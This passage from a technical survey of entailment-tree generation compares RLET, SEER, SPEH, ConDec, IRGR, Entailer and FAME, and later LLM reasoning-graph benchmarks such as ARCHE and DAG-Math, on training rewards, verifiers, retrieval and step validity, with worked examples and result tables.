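Here $K$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly less than 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. An early choice that spoils the later steps has a low return, even if the pair looked reasonable when it was chosen. Training makes a chosen pair more likely if its return is positive and less likely if it is negative.

However, the reward depends only on the premises, not on whether the conclusion follows. During this training, RLET by default joins the two chosen sentences with "and" instead of using a model to write a conclusion. *RLET* reports that BART often repeated one premise and lost the content of the other, which made the selector harder to train. Joining the sentences avoids this problem, but the selector then learns only the consequences of choosing bad premises, because it never encounters an invalid conclusion.

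### One tree written in two orders

RLET calculates its return over the steps in the order the model writes them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *SEER* that this order is often arbitrary, because separate branches of a tree don't depend on each other.

One of RLET's examples, with simpler wording and an added mistake, shows the problem. The hypothesis is that gravity causes Mars to orbit the sun. Step B should combine the facts that Mars is a planet and that Mars is in the solar system, but here the model picks a distractor instead of the second fact:

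```
STEP A (correct)
  Gravity causes orbits
  + Planets in the solar system orbit the sun
  -> Gravity causes planets in the solar system
     to orbit the sun

STEP B (wrong second premise)
  Mars is a kind of planet
  + Mars is red
  -> Mars is a red planet

STEP C
  conclusion of A + conclusion of B
  -> Gravity causes Mars to orbit the sun
```

Step B gets a reward of −1. Steps A and C get 1 each, because C combines the conclusions that correspond to the two in the reference tree. C is invalid, since nothing now establishes that Mars is in the solar system, but the reward doesn't measure this.

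The model could write A or B first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the wrong step B has a return of $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$ if it comes second, but $-1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71$ if it comes first. RLET's training would then make the same mistake less likely when B comes second and more likely when it comes first. A correct step B written first would have a return of 2.71, so over many samples the selector should still learn to prefer the correct step, although the order adds noise to the returns it learns from.

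SEER's return follows the tree instead:

$$\hat{G}_t = r_t + \gamma\, V(\text{parent of } t).$$

The parent is the step that uses the conclusion of step $t$, and $V$ is the return expected from there. A second model, called the critic, learns to estimate $V$. In the Mars tree, both A and B have C as their parent, so neither return includes the other step's reward. If the critic's estimates are exact and the rewards are the same as before, the returns are:

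| Step | Reward | RLET's return, order A, B, C | RLET's return, order B, A, C | Tree return, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| B | −1 | −0.10 | 0.71 | −0.10 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SEER also changes the rewards. A step counts as correct only if its conclusion is derived from exactly the same leaves as a conclusion in the reference tree. Step C uses the fact that Mars is red, so SEER would give it −1. The tree returns would then be 0.1 for A, −1.9 for B and −1 for C. This scores C more accurately, although A now loses reward for a mistake in another branch.

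SEER has a third reward, −0.5, for redundant steps, whose conclusions don't contribute to the final tree. RLET penalises these as heavily as wrong steps, which Chen and colleagues think discourages useful exploration.

SEER's selector is a T5-large that writes the labels of the premises, so it can choose any number of them, while RLET always combines two. Another T5-large, which receives only the premises, writes the conclusion. Chen and colleagues took this model from earlier work and did not train it further, so here too reinforcement learning improves only the choice of premises.

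### What the rewards add

Adding reinforcement learning to RLET raises its Overall AllCorrect on Task 1 from 33.0% to 34.8%. On Task 2, in a version that uses one of METGEN's models to write conclusions, the gain is much larger, from 16.2% to 25.4%. Some of this gain makes up for a weak supervised selector, since 16.2% is well below the 20.9% scored by the single-pass EntailmentWriter on T5-large. Still, the distractors in Task 2 give the selector far more wrong choices, so learning from its own choices should help most there.

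Chen and colleagues tested SEER's parts on Task 3:

| Version of SEER | Overall AllCorrect, Task 3 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 12.9 |
| Redundant steps penalised like wrong ones | 12.3 |
| Return follows the writing order | 11.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 9.1 |

Following the tree adds 1.8 points, or about six of the 340 test trees. The separate penalty for redundant steps adds about two trees, too few to show that it helps.

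SEER's lead over RLET on Task 3 (12.9% against 6.9%) is only partly due to better training. SEER uses a newer retriever, and RLET reaches 9.4% when given better retrieval than in its standard test. SEER can also match reference steps with more than two premises, which RLET cannot.

### Promising steps that lead nowhere

In *Step Feasibility-Aware and Error-Correctable Entailment Tree Generation*, Song, Wu and Cai (2024) present SPEH, a modified version of METGEN. It targets what they call false feasible steps, in which two premises seem to fit together but their conclusion is no use for the rest of the proof, even though the step may be valid. In one example, three premises all contain the word "object", which the proof needs until its last step. Combining the first two gives an acceptable conclusion that no longer contains the word, so it can't be combined with the third.

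METGEN's controller learns to score steps from the reference tree above other steps. SPEH adds comparisons between two correct steps. It measures each step's distance from the hypothesis as the average depth of its two premises in the tree, then trains the controller to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; G(\text{farther step}) - G(\text{nearer step}) + 0.1\big),$$

where $G$ is the controller's score. The same correct step can therefore be the better example in one comparison and the worse one in another. Song and colleagues reason that a step near the hypothesis has fewer chances to go wrong afterwards. This is only a rough guide, because a step far from the hypothesis may be essential.

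SPEH can also abandon a failing branch. After each iteration, METGEN keeps only the new states, but SPEH also considers those from the previous iteration. It removes every state that scores below the median on one measure, then ranks the rest and keeps the best four. SPEH is trained to rank a correct new state above a correct older one, and both above a wrong state. If a new step is bad, the state before it should rank higher, and the search can continue from there.

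In Song and colleagues' example, the search takes one correct step, then a wrong backward step from the hypothesis. SPEH discards the result, returns to the state with only the correct step and finds the right tree. But the median filter is crude because it removes about half of the states regardless of their quality.

On Task 1, the only task tested, SPEH scored 37.7% and METGEN scored 36.5%. In tests with a smaller controller, removing the new step comparisons lowered SPEH's score from 35.9% to 34.4%, and removing the backtracking lowered it to 34.7%. Each of these differences amounts to four or five trees.

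A third change makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the model that writes conclusions with the hypothesis in its input, whereas METGEN's forward modules receive only the premises. This may help the model write conclusions that resemble the reference, but it also means that content from the hypothesis can again leak into them.

### Near misses as training examples

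ConDec, by Su and colleagues, uses a single Flan-T5-Large to choose premises and write conclusions. The model receives the hypothesis, all the facts and the earlier steps. ConDec's new element is training on hard negatives, which are unwanted steps that look much like the correct one.

The simpler kind replaces the correct conclusion with a copy of one of the premises, to discourage premise copying. The other kind takes more work:

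1. A program replaces one premise of a reference step with another fact.
2. A separate model, the reasoner, writes a conclusion from the new premises.
3. Vera, an 11-billion-parameter model that estimates whether statements are plausible, scores the result.
4. The program keeps the step only if it scores at least 0.9.

For Task 2, this reduced 104,665 candidates to 21,948.

Training combines the usual loss with a contrastive loss. The system turns the input into a vector $z_x$ and each step into a vector $z_k$, with $z_s$ for the correct step, and minimises

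$$L_{\text{cont}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_x, z_s)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(z_x, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The sum covers the correct step, the hard negative and steps from other training examples. The constant $\tau$ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity matter. If the correct step has a similarity of 0.80 and the only negative has 0.75, the correct step gets 73% of the total. The loss falls as this share rises.

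The filter keeps the more plausible steps, so many of the negatives are not wrong. Three PhD students checked a sample and judged 60% of the negatives that passed the threshold to be reasonable, but only 36% when the threshold was 0.7. ConDec's reasoner writes a new conclusion to fit the new premises, whereas NLProofS's verifier trains on steps that keep the old conclusion after a premise has changed, which usually makes them invalid.

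One of Su and colleagues' negative examples shows how hard it is to separate invalid steps from valid ones. Its premises are that the sun is the closest star to Earth and that a source of light appears brighter as it gets closer. Its conclusion, which is also the tree's hypothesis, is that the sun will be the star that appears brightest from Earth. Most readers would accept this step, though it leaves out the fact that stars produce light. Training against such a step may discourage shortcuts, but it mainly teaches the model to reproduce the annotators' steps.

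The comparison is also between a step and the whole input rather than between a conclusion and its premises. The model can therefore learn which steps suit a problem without learning to ignore the hypothesis and uncited facts when it writes a conclusion.

### Matching the reference and reasoning validly

The four systems report these results on EntailmentBank:

| System | Main models | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) | Task 3 (%) | Human judgement of the output |
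|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLET | DeBERTa-base (184 million parameters), BART-large (406 million) | 34.8 | 25.7 | 6.9 | structure of 50 trees |
| SEER | two T5-large models (770 million each) | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 | types of error in 50 unmatched trees |
| SPEH | ALBERT (about 220 million), T5-large | 37.7 | – | – | 50 trees, compared with METGEN's |
| ConDec | Flan-T5-Large (about 800 million) | 37.9 | 34.7 | 7.1 | none |

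The percentages are Overall AllCorrect, so they measure agreement with the annotators. None of the systems has a measured step validity.

Raters found a valid structure in 76% of RLET's trees and 70% of those from the 11-billion-parameter EntailmentWriter, a difference of three trees in 50. They judged whether the chosen structure could support valid reasoning, not whether every written conclusion followed. Three graduate students compared SPEH's trees with METGEN's. They rated most pairs about equal, but somewhat preferred SPEH's conclusions and overall arguments.

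SEER improves premise selection more than it improves conclusions. On Task 1, it matches every step's premises in 52.6% of trees, ten points more than NLProofS, but its Overall AllCorrect is only 1.7 points higher. In 12% of trees, SEER has the right structure but at least one conclusion that doesn't match the reference, though some of these conclusions may be valid.

Of 50 unmatched trees that SEER produced for Task 2, 62% used wrong premises or combined premises wrongly, 18% stopped too early, 10% had the right structure but a wrong conclusion, and 10% were valid. Choosing premises is therefore still the most common problem when distractors are present, even after training on whole trees.

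### Correcting the generator or filtering its output

ConDec needs no verifier or search when it writes a proof, so it avoids the slowdown that they cause in NLProofS. It also scores higher on Task 2 (34.7% against 33.3%), but this compares ConDec with NLProofS's published result, which used the older T5-large. Su and colleagues' own tests of ConDec's training are more informative:

| Training of the stepwise generator | Overall AllCorrect, Task 2 (%) |
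|---|---|
| Correct steps only | 33.5 |
| With contrastive loss, no hard negatives | 32.4 |
| With copied premises as hard negatives | 34.1 |
| With both kinds of hard negatives | 34.7 |

Hard negatives improve agreement with the reference by 1.2 points, or about four trees, over ordinary stepwise training. This is a small gain, similar to the 1.5 points that search and verification added to NLProofS, but ConDec achieves it without slowing the system in use. Most of the computation it requires comes earlier, when the reasoner and Vera prepare the training examples.

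The evidence on validity favours filtering. Search and the verifier raised NLProofS's step validity by 12 points, while nobody has rated ConDec's steps. ConDec also gives users no separate score for rejecting doubtful proofs.

However, a filter cannot supply a good step that the generator never proposes, so the two approaches can complement each other. *FRVA* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used both. Adding contrastive training to its stepwise generator raised the Task 2 score from 31.5% to 33.3%. With contrastive training, backward reasoning and a filter for irrelevant facts already in place, adding a verifier raised the score from 33.5% to 34.7%, a gain of only about four trees.

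Even with both, 22% of the errors Fan and colleagues found in a sample of 50 wrong trees were conclusions that repeated a premise or steps the model had already written.

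## IRGR, Entailer and FAME: when the premises are not supplied

Verifiers and contrastive training help a model use the facts in its input, but they cannot supply a fact that is missing. In ordinary use, the model does not receive a short list of all the facts the tree needs, so it must search a corpus for its premises or write them itself.

Tests of Selection-Inference showed that citing premises by label prevents nearly all invented premises when the facts are supplied. When they are not, a label can only refer to a sentence that the search has already found. A model that writes its own premises can always produce more, but some may be false.

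Some premises are also missing from any general corpus. Dalvi and colleagues note that some trees need a fact about the situation in the question, such as "A ball rolls down a hill". A system has to take such facts from the question, which their baseline for Task 3, the whole-corpus task, does not do.

### IRGR: a new search after each step

EntailmentWriter searches the corpus once, before it writes anything. This tends to miss facts deep in the tree, which may share no words with the question. IRGR, the system in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, searches again between steps:

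1. A retriever searches the corpus, using the hypothesis and any conclusions the system has already drawn.
2. A T5-large model reads the retrieved facts and writes one step.
3. The conclusion joins the available statements and helps to guide the next search.

This could help with EntailmentBank's question about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide. Suppose the first search finds the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, and the model generates the conclusion that animals are a source of food for mosquitoes. The next search can then look for facts about animals and may find that they breathe out carbon dioxide. The loop also makes the limit on T5's input less of a problem, because the input has to hold only the facts that might be useful in the next step.

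IRGR's retriever finds 68.3% of the necessary facts within 25 sentences, compared with 59.8% for the baseline. The gain may be smaller, since Dalvi and colleagues report 66.1% for their own retriever. But a few points of recall matter when a tree needs all its leaves. If a tree has four leaves and the retriever finds each independently, it finds all four 13% of the time at 59.8% recall and 22% of the time at 68.3%.

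On Task 3, IRGR scores 11.5% in Overall AllCorrect, or about 39 of the 340 test trees. The 11-billion-parameter EntailmentWriter scores 2.9%, or about ten trees. IRGR also uses a different retriever and writes one step at a time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of searching between steps. METGEN, which also works in steps but uses EntailmentWriter's single search, reaches 8.6%.

IRGR gets the leaves exactly right in only 11.8% of trees, about 40 in all, but when it does, its tree almost always matches the reference. Finding the facts is still the main obstacle, although the trees whose leaves it finds are probably smaller and easier.

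The published scores for IRGR and EntailmentWriter were revised from those in the original conference papers, probably because of the bug in EntailmentBank's scoring code, which overlooked missing conclusions. The bug should hardly affect Overall AllCorrect, because a tree that lacks a conclusion also lacks a step and fails anyway. EntailmentWriter's overall score on Task 3 was 2.9% before and after the correction.

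Searching between steps also gives errors a new way to spread. If IRGR draws a wrong conclusion, its next search looks for facts that fit that conclusion. These facts are real, so the finished tree may mislead the reader without containing any invented leaves. IRGR has no verifier to stop this, and unsupported conclusions were the most common fault among its failed steps.

Searching between steps has not become standard practice. Rathee, V and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-time Corpus Feedback* that most systems combining a language model with document retrieval still retrieve once and then generate an answer.

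### Entailer: premises from the model's own knowledge

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) removed the need for a corpus. The system works backwards from a possible answer, writing premises that would support it. None of its proofs is connected by Creswell and Shanahan's definition, because the system is given no facts and so invents every leaf. The more useful test for such a system is whether its leaves are true.

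Entailer is a single T5 model with 11 billion parameters that does three jobs:

- It reads a hypothesis $H$ and writes a set of premises $P$ that might entail it.
- It reads one statement and gives it a **direct score**, $s_d$, from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be true.
- It reads the premises and the hypothesis and gives the step an **entailment score**, $s_e$, for whether the hypothesis would follow if the premises were true.

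For the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal, the model generates the premises that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. It assigns the first premise a direct score of 0.995 and the step an entailment score of 0.998.

A proof's score is the product of the scores of its premises and the entailment score. A statement can have both a direct score and a proof score, and the higher one counts:

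$$s_r(H) = s_e(P \vdash H)\prod_i s(p_i), \qquad s(H) = \max\big(s_d(H),\, s_r(H)\big).$$

Here $P \vdash H$ is the step from the premises to the hypothesis. One of Tafjord and colleagues' examples is the hypothesis that a suit of armor conducts electricity. The model is unsure about this but confident about the premises. With made-up scores and a made-up second step, the search could go like this:

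```
HYPOTHESIS
  A suit of armor conducts electricity   direct  0.62

PROVE THE HYPOTHESIS
  A suit of armor is made of metal       direct  0.98
  Metals conduct electricity             direct  0.97
  Does the hypothesis follow?            0.96
  Proof score   0.98 x 0.97 x 0.96     = 0.91

PROVE THE FIRST PREMISE
  A suit of armor is made of steel       direct  0.96
  Steel is a metal                       direct  0.99
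  Does the premise follow?               0.99
  Proof score   0.96 x 0.99 x 0.99     = 0.94
```

The first proof raises the hypothesis's score from 0.62 to 0.91, so Entailer keeps it. The second proof scores lower than the 0.98 its conclusion already had, so Entailer discards it and leaves the premise as a leaf. SCSearch and NLProofS build on supplied facts, whereas Entailer stops at statements it already scores highly.

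To answer a multiple-choice question, Entailer turns each option into a hypothesis. In its best configuration, it samples six possible first steps for each hypothesis, drops those with any score below 0.5, and extends the best remaining step to a depth of at most three. It then picks the option with the highest-scoring proof. Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs faithful because the choice of answer depends on them.

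### Why a valid step is not enough

EntailmentBank has no false premises or invalid steps to learn from. Tafjord and colleagues collected some by having an early version of Entailer write one-step proofs for the wrong answers to the training questions. A typical argument was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs.

Crowdworkers judged whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. Their instructions gave the example "dogs are animals and animals can fly, so dogs can fly", which counts as good reasoning even though the second premise is false. They labeled 7,013 premises and 3,391 steps.

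Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, later used these steps and counted 1,827 of them, or 54%, as valid. Nearly all of these valid steps led to wrong answers, so most must have relied on a false premise or overlooked an exception. A verifier that checks only whether conclusions follow from their premises, like the one in NLProofS, should accept more than half of these bad proofs. It can skip checking the facts only when someone has already confirmed them.

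### Entailer's answers and its human ratings

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on two sets of science questions without further training. On OpenBookQA, picking the option with the best proof gave the right answer 75.2% of the time, the same as picking the option with the highest direct score. On QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another, proofs gave 75.4% and direct scores 74.1%. Building proofs therefore didn't noticeably change accuracy. Allowing proofs three levels deep instead of one made no significant difference either, but each question took about 360 seconds instead of 80.

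Six people from the researchers' institute then rated Entailer's one-step proofs for 100 OpenBookQA questions that it had answered correctly. They also rated free-form explanations from Macaw, an existing question-answering model. They did not know that two systems were involved. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version in 57% of cases and Macaw's in 23%.

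The raters judged about 90% of Entailer's premises to be correct. They were unsure about nearly all of the rest, often because the wording was vague, and called only one premise incorrect. But these were proofs of correct answers, where false premises should be rarest.

Proofs of wrong answers look different. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong through its proofs but right through its direct scores:

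| Cause of the wrong answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| False premise | 33 |
| Premise that nearly repeats the hypothesis | 20 |
| Conclusion that plainly doesn't follow | 10 |
| Unsound guess from an effect to its cause | 9 |
| Overlooked exception | 8 |
| Faulty question | 20 |

In one of the proofs with a false premise, the conclusion that plants in a desert grow closer together rests on the premises that a desert has little water and that plants move closer together to conserve it. The conclusion follows, but the second premise is wrong. Errors from overlooked exceptions are subtler. For example, Entailer derived that seeds are often found inside a strawberry from the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a fruit.

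This sample leaves out the questions that both methods got wrong. False premises may be more common in those questions, since the model's direct judgement was also wrong.

### What a self-check can establish

Entailer checks whether the model rates a premise as true when it judges the premise on its own, because a model can write a sentence to support an answer and then reject the same sentence in isolation. Tafjord and colleagues define a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They call proofs built from such statements truthful, meaning that the proofs reflect the model's own beliefs.

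However, a belief in this sense can be false. In the researchers' example, an imagined conversation, Entailer's answer is that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The step is valid, and a model with the belief that copper is magnetic would give that premise a high score. The error is found only because the user knows that copper is not magnetic and corrects it.

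A self-check helps more when the model makes different mistakes in judging premises than in writing them. Suppose 20% of the premises it writes are false and the check accepts 95% of the true ones. If the check rejects 80% of the false premises, only 5% of the premises that pass are false. If the model makes mostly the same mistakes in both tasks and the check rejects only 10% of the false premises, 19% of the premises that pass are false, barely less than the original 20%.

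Entailer's check relies partly on human judgment, because the model was trained on crowdworkers' labels that marked some statements as false. These labels should improve the check, but Tafjord and colleagues did not measure by how much. They argue that removing the checks would necessarily make the proofs worse, and they report that looking at some samples confirmed this. The argument holds only if the checks reject bad premises more readily than good ones, and the size of the checks' benefit to the proofs is unknown.

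A high score also doesn't show that a premise explains anything. A premise that rewords the hypothesis will probably get about the same direct score as the hypothesis, so the "proof" only repeats the model's direct answer. The model can also rate two contradictory statements as true, which leaves its beliefs unclear, and Entailer has no way of dealing with such contradictions.

### FAME: planning what to look up and what to infer

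FAME, which Hong and colleagues built after METGEN, takes its leaves from a corpus, as IRGR does, but does not search after every step. A controller based on T5-large chooses among three actions: **retrieve**, which searches the corpus using the hypothesis or an available sentence as the query; **entail**, which draws a conclusion from chosen premises; and **end**. Each new search replaces the old facts but keeps the intermediate conclusions.

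One of the paper's examples, with simpler wording, shows why a second search can be necessary:

```
HYPOTHESIS
  Plants use chlorophyll to produce sugar in photosynthesis

RETRIEVE with the hypothesis: 25 facts, including
  Photosynthesis turns carbon dioxide, water and
  sunlight into carbohydrates
  Carbohydrates are made of sugars

ENTAIL from these two facts
  int1: Photosynthesis turns carbon dioxide, water
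        and sunlight into sugar

RETRIEVE with int1: 25 facts, including
  Chlorophyll is a part of a plant used in photosynthesis

ENTAIL from int1 and the fact about chlorophyll
  int2: Plants use chlorophyll to produce sugar
        in photosynthesis

END: proved
```

The first 25 facts mention chlorophyll several times but don't include the one that the last step uses.

A wrong choice early on can make a good tree impossible, so FAME tries out sequences of actions before it commits itself. It uses Monte-Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play board games. For each possible action $a$ in a state $s$, the search keeps a value $Q$, based on the best results that have followed the action so far, and a count $N$ of how often it has tried the action. The controller's own estimate of the action's likelihood is $P$. The search picks the action with the highest

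$$Q(s,a) + 0.2\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. Suppose two actions have likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, and the search has tried the first four times and the second never. If the first has a value of 0.10, its total is 0.148 and the second's is 0.16, so the search tries the second. If the first has a value of 0.50, the search tries the first again. FAME runs 30 such trials for each answer option.

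The values come from a verifier that scores the tree after each trial. Half of the score is the average validity of the steps, and the other half measures how well the final conclusion supports the hypothesis. Both halves are necessary because FAME gives the hypothesis to the model that writes the conclusions, and it can leak into them.

This happened with a question about how long the Moon takes to go around Earth. For the wrong option, 7 days, FAME took the facts that an orbit takes one month and that a week has 7 days, and concluded that an orbit takes 7 days. The half of the score that measures support for the option was 1.0, but the validity of the step was only 0.0009. For the correct option, 30 days, FAME used the fact that a month has 28 to 31 days, and the validity was 0.988. Averaging in the controller's confidence gave the wrong option a score of 0.25 and the right one 0.96.

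### Accuracy and the value of planning

FAME answered 67.1% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly when it had to search the whole corpus, compared with 53.1% for Entailer. Hong and colleagues ran Entailer on T5-large to match FAME, whereas its creators tested an 11-billion-parameter version. The difference in size probably matters, because the smaller Entailer scored 45.6% on OpenBookQA in their tests, compared with 75.2% in the original Entailer paper. FAME scored 46.6% there, one point more than the smaller Entailer. It kept most of its lead on WorldTreeQA, a set of science questions that don't appear in EntailmentBank, with 61.5% against 50.7%.

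Planning seems to help FAME answer correctly. With the same number of actions, tree search got 67.7% of the development questions right, beam search 64.2%, and taking the controller's first choice 59.1%. But tree search's lead over beam search is only about seven of 187 questions. When Hong and colleagues used FAME to explain the correct answers, it matched 11.9% of the reference trees on Task 3, just one or two trees more than IRGR.

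### The 2023 ratings of steps

Matching the annotators says little about validity, so three students rated the trees that four systems wrote for 50 test questions. They judged three things:

- **Facts.** Is each leaf true in the real world?
- **Steps.** Does each conclusion follow from its premises? A conclusion that merely repeated a premise counted as invalid.
- **Support.** Does the final conclusion support the answer that the system chose, even if that answer is wrong?

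A tree was flawless if it passed on all three.

| System | True facts (%) | Valid steps (%) | Answer supported (%) | Flawless trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | 100.0 | 66.0 | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| Entailer (T5-large) | 72.8 | 48.0 | 82.0 | 24.0 |
| ChatGPT | 100.0 | 38.3 | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 with chain-of-thought prompting | 100.0 | 23.2 | 72.0 | 4.0 |

The three systems that used only true facts all worked from the corpus. GPT-3 and ChatGPT had 25 retrieved facts in their prompts, so their perfect scores don't show that they would avoid inventing facts without them. Entailer wrote its own premises, and more than a quarter of them were incorrect. Its creators' study reported a much better result, with roughly 90% correct, but it used a larger model and limited its sample to correct answers.

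ChatGPT's 38.3% comes from the version of 15 December 2022, which received a description of the task but no worked examples. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might have improved the result. The figure can't be used to judge later models, which are far more capable.

The more lasting finding is that ChatGPT's answers were correct much more often than its explanations. It got 92% of the answers right, well above FAME's accuracy, but only 14% of its trees were flawless. In nearly half of the cases, the tree's final conclusion didn't support the answer ChatGPT gave. So most of those answers did not come from the reasoning in the trees.

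### Where a false premise can enter

The three systems guard against different errors:

| System | Source of the leaves | Main way for a bad premise to enter | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRGR | corpus | an invalid conclusion that later steps and searches use | a reader who checks the steps |
| Entailer | the model itself | a false statement that the model accepts | the model's truth score, or a user who knows better |
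| FAME | corpus | an invalid conclusion that later steps use | the step verifier |

Taking leaves from a corpus keeps out false ones only if the corpus is accurate. It does not prevent false conclusions, which become premises when later steps cite them. FAME's verifier catches many of these but not all. In a sample of 100 trees that it had scored highly enough to use as training examples, 9% were invalid. Invalid steps caused 40% of the wrong answers in a sample of 50. In one of them, FAME started from the fact that planting trees has a positive impact on the environment, added that negative is the opposite of positive, and concluded that planting a tree has a negative impact.

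Another 32% of FAME's wrong answers came from errors made before the reasoning started, when the question and option were turned into a hypothesis. For example, a question about why sound travels faster in saltwater became the hypothesis that "saltwater is likely to travel faster than freshwater". No search of the corpus could produce a sound proof of that, and a verifier that compares steps with the hypothesis cannot detect that the hypothesis itself is wrong.

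Dalvi and colleagues had suggested combining the two sources of premises by having a model write the fact it needs, then search the corpus for a sentence that supports it. This would test a premise like "Copper is magnetic" without relying on the model's own assessment. A failed search would be harder to interpret, because a corpus of about 12,000 sentences leaves out many true facts.

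## Reasoning graphs from general-purpose language models

The 2023 ratings of ChatGPT's trees are too old to apply to its successors, which normally reason in prose. Researchers who want a graph of that reasoning either ask the model to write one or have another model extract it from the finished text.

Both approaches have found the same kinds of faults as in older systems, including unsupported conclusions, missing premises and copied premises. They also add a new difficulty, because an error in a recovered graph may come from the recovery rather than the reasoning. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't describe the best current systems.

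### Arguments from scientific papers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCHE*, tested whether ten models could lay out the argument of a scientific paper as a tree, using the introductions of 70 articles from *Nature Communications*. For each article, the model received the introduction and about 550 short statements that GPT-4o had extracted from it and from the abstracts of the papers it cites. The root of the tree had to be the paper's central research idea.

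Each step must belong to one of three types, and each premise needs a label for its role:

- **Deduction** applies a general rule to a case.
- **Induction** draws a general conclusion from cases and a pattern they share.
- **Abduction** explains an observation using existing knowledge.

Every sentence in the tree also has three numbers that identify its source. If the model adds a sentence itself, the numbers are (0, 0, 0). Models may therefore invent premises as long as they mark them, which makes sense because scientific papers leave much of their background unstated.

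The model writes the whole tree in one pass. A script then checks for structural faults, such as a second root, a cycle, a disconnected sentence or an invalid label. If it finds any, it sends the tree back to the same model with a list of the faults, and the model has to rewrite it. The script sent back between 53% and 83% of the trees, depending on the model. It can't check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

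Li and colleagues score the result in two ways. Reasoning edge accuracy is the share of attempted steps that are correct:

$$\text{REA} = \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all attempted steps}}.$$

A step counts as correct if its labels form a permitted combination and at least two of three judging models accept the inference. OpenAI's o3 summarises the paper's main idea and lists its key terms, usually eight to ten. Entity coverage, the measure of completeness, is the share of these terms that appear in the tree's correct steps.

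| Model | Correct steps (%) | Key terms covered (%) | Correct among well-formed steps, lowest and highest of the three types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4 | 54.1 | 56–73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 56.7 | 57–60 |
| o3 | 35.6 | 60.5 | 40–57 |
| Grok 3 | 33.1 | 53.8 | 74–87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 28.8 | 53.1 | 50–64 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 (thinking) | 28.2 | 55.3 | 47–54 |
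| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.2 | 69.7 | 42–59 |
| Grok 4 | 22.2 | 61.7 | 37–58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1 | 28.7 | 41–59 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 24.3 | 57–63 |

The low scores in the first column partly reflect trouble with the format. GPT-4o scores lowest, but the judges accepted about 60% of its steps when the labels were correct. At most about a quarter of its steps were well formed, compared with at least 60% of o3's. The last column shows that the models also made errors when the format was right. For every model except Grok 3, the judges rejected the conclusions of at least a quarter of the well-formed steps, and often half.

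Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. This holds among the stronger models, where Claude Opus 4 covers the most terms but gets only 24% of its steps right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 do badly on both measures.

One of the bad trees that Li and colleagues print, from a paper on capturing carbon dioxide from seawater, has some familiar faults. With shorter wording, it begins like this:

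```
Direct air capture is costly and uses much energy
    -> Direct air capture is currently costly
       and uses much energy

Developing carbon capture technology is crucial
    -> If direct air capture is costly and uses much
       energy, then other methods are needed

Both conclusions above
    -> Other methods are needed
```

The first conclusion copies its premise. The second is a rule the model made up, and it doesn't follow from the statement that carbon capture is crucial. The third follows from its premises but depends on that rule.

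The last step of the same tree has a different problem. It concludes that solar-powered devices are worth developing because other methods are needed, seawater has potential and these devices are suitable. The step counts as wrong because all three premises are labelled as cases and none as a rule, although many readers would accept it as an argument for a research idea.

The judging adds some uncertainty because the panel included models that were also being tested, although Li and colleagues report that the panel agreed with human annotators more than 88% of the time. The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about whether the third judge was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o.

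ARCHE also can't show which part of the task causes the invalid steps. The models write everything in one pass, work towards a conclusion they have already identified, and have to follow a complicated format. According to the prompt, more nodes bring a higher score, which may encourage padding. The models are also reconstructing somebody else's argument, so a bad tree doesn't necessarily mean they would reason badly if they were answering a question themselves.

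### Correct answers with unused steps

Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025), in *DAG-Math*, had models write out their own solutions to competition problems as graphs. Each step gives a justification, then the earlier steps it depends on, then its conclusion:

```
STEP 4
  Edge:     Step 1 contains log(x - 1), and a logarithm
            is defined only for positive numbers
  Parents:  Step 1
  Node:     x must be greater than 1
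```

A solution is called logically closed if each conclusion except the final answer is cited by some later step. The perfect reasoning rate is the share of attempts that are logically closed and reach the right answer. Checking for closure detects unused conclusions, the same fault as in EntailmentWriter's disconnected trees.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem. The fourth column is the perfect reasoning rate divided by the share of correct answers.

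| Model | Correct answers (%) | Correct and closed (%) | Closed among correct solutions (%) | Average steps in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 | 17.0 | 32 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1 | 15.8 | 37 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4 | 15.9 | 43 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.5 | 20.9 | 69 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 16.8 | 63 | 15.9 |

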